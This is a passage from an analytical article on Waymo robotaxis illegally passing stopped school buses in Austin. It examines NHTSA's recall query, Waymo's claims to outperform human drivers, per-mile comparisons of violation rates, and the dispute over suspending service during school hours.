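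Koopman doubted that more data would be enough. He suspected that Waymo's newer software is hard to correct in rare situations, and he argued that the company's testing could no longer be trusted, because it had let a fault reach the road and the violations had continued after the repair. He thought school districts would be justified in wanting to watch Waymo validate its next repair. He also pointed out that Waymo had driven most of its 100 million miles on earlier versions of the software, so those miles are weaker evidence about the current version than they seem. The August release supports this point, because according to Waymo, earlier versions did not show the fault.

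Koopman overstated the number of failed repairs when he counted the November update and the December recall as two. Austin ISD's January statement also listed them separately, but the recall brought no new software. The violations since then are therefore evidence against only one release, unless the improvements Waymo said in October it had already made were an earlier attempt to fix the same problem.

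In January, Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement in our performance since our software update", but it gave no figures. The Austin counts are equally consistent with that claim and with a much smaller change.

### The recall query opened in November 2026

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on November 6, 2026, replacing its earlier evaluation. The query covers 2,895 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

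According to Bot Mutiny, the agency wrote in its opening document that it had identified "a large number of reported incidents" in the earlier evaluation, and that "a majority" of them happened after November 17, 2025. The agency withheld both the total and the number Waymo had reported as confidential, so readers can't work out how many incidents happened after that date or what exact share they made up.

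The public counts suggest instead that most violations came before the update. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 25 by mid-November 2025, and at most about ten that may have happened later have been made public since. If NHTSA's total includes all 25, a majority after the update would require at least 26 more, most of which neither the agency nor Waymo has described publicly. These could come from cities whose buses have no cameras, or from Waymo's own records of uncited events, which NHTSA requested in December 2025. Alternatively, NHTSA may have left out many of the early violations, in which case a majority would require fewer later ones.

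Even if a large majority of the incidents happened after the update, the cars might still have improved. The period before the update, from the start of Austin's school year to mid-November 2025, had twelve and a half school weeks. The period from the end of the rollout to the opening of the query lasted nearly a year and had about 35. At a steady rate, close to three-quarters of the incidents across both periods would have happened after the update. NHTSA's statement does show that the November release did not end the problem.

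### No citations since March

In response to news of the query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March, Bot Mutiny reported. That is consistent with the last publicly dated violation, which occurred on March 25. In their coverage of the query, Reuters and Bot Mutiny did not mention any violations from the school year that began in August 2026.

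If the claim is right, it is much better evidence of improvement than anything from the previous winter. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, assuming Austin's school calendar resembled the previous year's. At the winter rate of 0.9 a week, the district would have recorded about 18 violations. Even one violation every three weeks would have produced six or seven. Zero violations would be hard to explain by luck, especially since the fleet was growing.

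Waymo's claim is about citations, and its cars can pass a bus illegally without receiving one. The first known case of the recalled fault led to no citation. Most places where Waymo operates may have no cameras on their buses, and Atlanta's officers don't ticket driverless cars on the spot. Notices also arrive some time after the violation, so counts for the most recent weeks are the least certain. Austin's bus cameras are the best check on Waymo's claim, and the city's school district could show whether violations involving its own buses have stopped by publishing an up-to-date count.

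Waymo's claim and NHTSA's can both be true. Either most of the later incidents happened between November and March and the cars have improved since, or many of the incidents never led to a citation, which would make citations a poor measure of how often the cars still pass stopped buses. A monthly breakdown of the confidential figures would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

Waymo also hasn't said what changed in the spring. It regularly releases new driving software, and a later release may have used the data from Austin or changed how the cars respond to remote workers. Waymo could also have routed its cars away from certain streets at certain hours. If any of these changes caused the lull in violations, the lull would be weak evidence about the November 2025 release, the remedy NHTSA is examining.

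NHTSA can close a recall query without further action if it is satisfied with the remedy. If the remedy was inadequate, the agency can press Waymo for a new or expanded recall, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of TechCrunch's coverage. Waymo could also file one before NHTSA reaches a conclusion, much as it did in December 2025. NHTSA could treat a different cause, such as trouble recognizing a bus's lights, as a separate defect. The query does not cover Waymo's newer sixth-generation cars, which must obey the same school bus laws.

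According to St-Pierre, Waymo said it would answer NHTSA's questions and that it favored further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that changes over time. If a later release ended the violations, the remedy on Waymo's recall form was incomplete, and NHTSA will have to decide whether the company should have reported that release too.

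## Comparison with human drivers and the dispute over suspending service

Waymo compared its cars with human drivers to defend its record around school buses and its decision to keep operating during school hours. It claimed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and that they have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The pedestrian claim is based on a lot of data but has little to do with whether the cars obey school bus stop arms. Waymo has published no data for the school bus claim, though Austin's camera records allow a rough check.

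### What Waymo claimed

When it announced the recall in December 2025, Waymo said the update had "meaningfully improved performance to a level better than human drivers", Community Impact reported. It was early to be sure of that, because the whole fleet had been running the new software for only 18 days, including Thanksgiving, and Austin had already recorded another violation. On January 23, Waymo's Mauricio Peña again called its performance around school buses "superior to human drivers", in the statement Blad quoted.

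Earlier in January, Waymo had told FOX 7 Austin only that it was "invested in demonstrating" performance that exceeds that of human drivers. Koopman correctly noted that this statement describes an aim, not a result, but Waymo claimed both before and after it that its vehicles already outperform human drivers.

Waymo gave no figures on any of these occasions. Its Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly before deciding on the recall, so the company evidently has some comparison.

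The pedestrian claim comes from a comparison that Waymo publishes and regularly updates. Waymo reported that through December 2025 its cars had driven 170.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had five crashes that injured a pedestrian. It estimated that average human drivers would have had 66 over the same distance, so its cars had about 92% fewer. By June 2026, Waymo reported seven such crashes for its cars, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers.

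Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It takes the human rate from police records, raises it to allow for unreported injury crashes, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crashes are counted regardless of fault. Five crashes is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the human rate is probably at least five times Waymo's.

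*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury insurance claims than the general driving population. Quartz (2026) noted that analysts see Waymo's crash data as limited because the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

Crash counts don't include cases where a car passes a school bus's extended stop arm without hitting anyone. None of the 11 types into which Waymo sorts its crashes concerns school buses.

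### How often people pass school buses

In January 2026, Travis Pickford of the Austin ISD police told FOX 7 Austin that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations. He conceded that Waymo's 24 seemed like "a small drop in the bucket", but said that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second.

The district had mailed more than 6,700 citations between August and early December 2025, according to NewsNation, so the 7,000 figure almost certainly covers about five months, the same period as Waymo's 24. Ekbatani made it sound like a yearly total, reporting that the district now sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes, down from 10,000 to 12,000 a year before it installed its current cameras. If the figure covers only five months, the apparent drop may come from comparing part of a year with whole years.

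The 98% figure is weaker evidence that fines work than it sounds. Roughly 1% of Austin's residents received a violation that semester. If the cameras had caught people at random and the fines had changed nobody's behavior, about 99% of those caught once would still have received no second violation that semester. Someone caught in December also had only a few days to reoffend. The fines may well work, but showing this would require comparing the same drivers before and after they were fined.

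Koopman used the figure to argue that people are "more trainable" than a Waymo car. The comparison is also lopsided because Waymo owns the whole Austin fleet, so every violation after its first counts as a repeat. Counted this way, a taxi company with 200 human drivers would also look like a repeat offender. But Waymo's cars all run the same software, so it makes some sense to treat them as one driver with 24 violations, although that driver would cover far more miles than any person.

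In a one-day national count during the 2025–2026 school year, 101,334 school bus drivers reported 56,024 illegal passes, according to School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'*. From this count, the association of state officials that runs the survey estimated 38.4 million illegal passes a year, down from 39.3 million the year before. The total is approximate because bus drivers volunteer for the survey and count passes while working.

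The survey found about one illegal pass for every two bus drivers that day. Austin's cameras recorded about one a day for every six or seven buses. Austin's drivers may be more careful, or the district may count more strictly, since both BusPatrol's staff and the police review the footage before anyone receives a citation. Either way, comparing Waymo's camera-recorded violations with the national survey would make the company look better than it should. Austin's drivers are the better comparison, because the same cameras recorded them and the same officers reviewed the footage.

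Waymo's few dozen violations without a collision show very little about how safely its cars pass school buses, because careless human drivers would very probably have had the same result. NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin that vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023. At around 40 million illegal passes a year, that is roughly one death for every 11 million passes, though injuries are more common.

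### Koopman's estimate, adjusted for mileage

Koopman divided Waymo's 24 violations by the roughly 200 cars in its Austin fleet and got a rate of 12%. He estimated a rate of about 1% for human drivers, which matches 7,000 violations among some 700,000 residents. By this measure, Waymo's rate was 12 times the human rate.

The calculation treats a robotaxi as equivalent to one resident, but a robotaxi drives much more. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles imply about 1,000 miles per car per week. Drivers in the Austin area covered 44.9 million miles a day in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Urbanized Areas* (2026), or about 174 miles a week for each of the area's 1.81 million people. Each Waymo car therefore drove nearly as much as six residents, and adjusting for this shrinks the gap from twelvefold to about twofold.

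NHTSA's vehicle count was probably too low, which would make 1,000 miles too high as a national average. Waymo's mileage in Austin does not depend on that count. The company's cars had driven 3.22 million miles there by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 10.72 million by December, according to Waymo. The increase averages about 285,000 miles a week, which equals the weekly driving of about 1,600 residents.

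School buses rarely stop on freeways, which carry more than 40% of the Austin area's traffic. Excluding freeways, the area's driving comes to about 100 miles a week per resident. At that rate, Waymo's cars drove as many miles as about 2,900 residents, assuming the cars stayed off freeways in Austin.

The table shows how many violations Austin's human drivers would have committed over Waymo's miles between August 2025 and mid-January 2026, under each assumption.

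| Basis of comparison | Expected from human drivers | Recorded for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| One Waymo car counts as one resident, as in Koopman | 2 | 24 |
| 1,000 miles per Waymo car per week, all roads | 12 | 24 |
| Waymo's Austin mileage, all roads | 16 | 24 |
| Waymo's Austin mileage, with human freeway driving left out | 29 | 24 |

The adjustment removes most, and possibly all, of the gap. Per mile, Waymo's cars seem to have passed stopped buses about as often as Austin's drivers did, within a factor of two. The estimate is rough because the 700,000 figure is rounded and excludes people who commute into the district.

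Miles driven are still a poor substitute for encounters with stopped school buses. Robotaxis operate late at night, when school buses aren't running. If a quarter of Waymo's miles fell during school bus hours, compared with half of other drivers' miles, the 29 expected violations in the last row would drop to about 14, and Waymo would again look worse than human drivers. Location also matters, since a car that stays downtown may encounter few school buses.

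Dividing violations by encounters would deal with both problems. School Transportation News reported that Michael Hout, a psychologist who studies illegal passing, made a similar case to school transport staff. He wanted data on drivers who stop legally, along with routes and times of day, because a count of violations has no baseline. Peña's figure of thousands of school bus encounters a week does not show how many of those buses had their red lights on. The equivalent figure for human drivers is also missing, but bus cameras could supply it if someone counted the cars that stopped.

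### Whether the update made the cars better than people

Waymo's claim concerned its cars after the update. The district added five violations to its count after mid-November. One occurred on December 1, and FOX 7 Austin dated the other four to December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. Human drivers would have committed between five and nine over the same distance in those school weeks. Waymo's cars may have committed violations as often as human drivers or only a little more than half as often, but five cases are too few to tell.

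Waymo later said it had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny could not check this claim, but it allows a better comparison with human drivers. Waymo's cars drove about 400,000 miles a week in Austin in the first half of 2026. At the previous fall's rate, human drivers covering that distance would have committed at least 25 violations in the school weeks from March to early November. If Waymo had none, and the cameras worked as before, its cars are now better than Austin's drivers at stopping for school buses. Waymo first claimed they were better in December 2025, when nobody could have known that.

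### The case for keeping the cars away

Austin ISD asked Waymo in November to suspend service, then repeated the request on December 4 and again in January. Atlanta's schools also asked Waymo to stop driving during school hours, according to Blad.

Koopman put the districts' case in engineering terms. A driverless car has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker intends it to drive, such as certain streets or dry weather. The car must work safely in those conditions. Koopman argued that Waymo had been treating stopped school buses as part of the domain even though its cars were handling them incorrectly. He said Waymo should have excluded them from the domain until it had a proven repair, by having its cars avoid stopped school buses where possible and shut down safely when they met one.

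Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe in any specific situation as a "careful and competent" human driver. Much of the dispute is over which human drivers to use for comparison. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in general, including those who commit the 7,000 violations. A careful driver almost never passes a stopped school bus, so Waymo's cars could do better than the average driver and still fall well short of Koopman's standard.

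A standard applied situation by situation could keep a car off the road for one fault even if the car prevented many more injuries elsewhere. Shutting down when the car meets a stopped school bus also depends on the car recognizing the bus and its signals, and that recognition may have failed in some of the violations. Avoiding the times or places where school buses operate does not require the car to recognize them.

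### Whether a good crash record is an answer

Koopman compared Waymo's defense to a driver contesting a ticket for passing a stopped school bus on the grounds that he had done it dozens of times and had not hit a child yet. No court should accept that argument, and the law has no exception for people who usually drive well. But Waymo paid its tickets and cited its crash record in answer to a different question, whether it should stop driving for eight hours a day. The overall risk to people is relevant to that question.

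The record also has some bearing on how dangerous each violation was. A car that is good at avoiding pedestrians is less likely to hit a child who steps out from behind a bus, though it still could, because a bus can hide a child until the last moment. In Santa Monica, a girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, Blad reported. The braking probably spared her a worse injury, but stopping for a school bus is meant to keep cars out of a child's path altogether. On December 19, according to Blad, a Waymo car in Austin drove through the opposing lane as a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus.

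A low crash rate cannot show that the school bus fault is gone, and it does not make the violations legal.

### What a halt would have cost

The district's proposed suspension hours cover about a quarter of the week. If Waymo's driving in Austin is spread evenly, a halt during those hours would have removed about 70,000 miles a week. Waymo reported 0.65 injury crashes per million miles in Austin through December 2025, compared with 3.34 for human drivers. At those rates, if people had driven all of those miles instead, there would have been about one more injury crash every five weeks.

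Austin was then recording about 1.5 Waymo violations a week. A halt would have prevented as many injury crashes as it added only if about one violation in eight injured someone. None of the 24 violations did, and the national figures suggest that the real risk is far lower. The halt would probably have led to more injuries than it prevented.

That calculation favors Waymo in some ways. It assumes that every passenger would have ridden with an average human driver instead, when some would have taken a bus or stayed home. It also counts a bruised passenger the same as a badly injured child. In November 2025, the district did not know why the cars were driving past its buses or whether the next failure would be worse. Its legal duty was to its students, who gained nothing from the robotaxi service and had not agreed to any added risk.

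As alternatives to a citywide halt, Koopman suggested keeping the cars away from scheduled bus stops around their stop times, putting safety drivers in cars that operate near school buses, or having the cars treat every stopped school bus as loading, whatever its lights show. He noted that Austin ISD has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Avoiding the stops would have removed far fewer miles of service than the district's demand, and Waymo later showed that it could impose such limits when it restricted freeway driving while working on a fault. Treating every stopped bus as loading would have the minor drawback of sometimes leaving a car waiting behind a broken-down bus.

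Waymo has not said publicly whether it considered any of these, and it has not published its own assessment of the risk. At the Senate hearing in February 2026, Peña said the company was evaluating each incident and had already added some fixes to its software. He did not commit to keeping the cars away from school buses in the meantime, The Verge reported.
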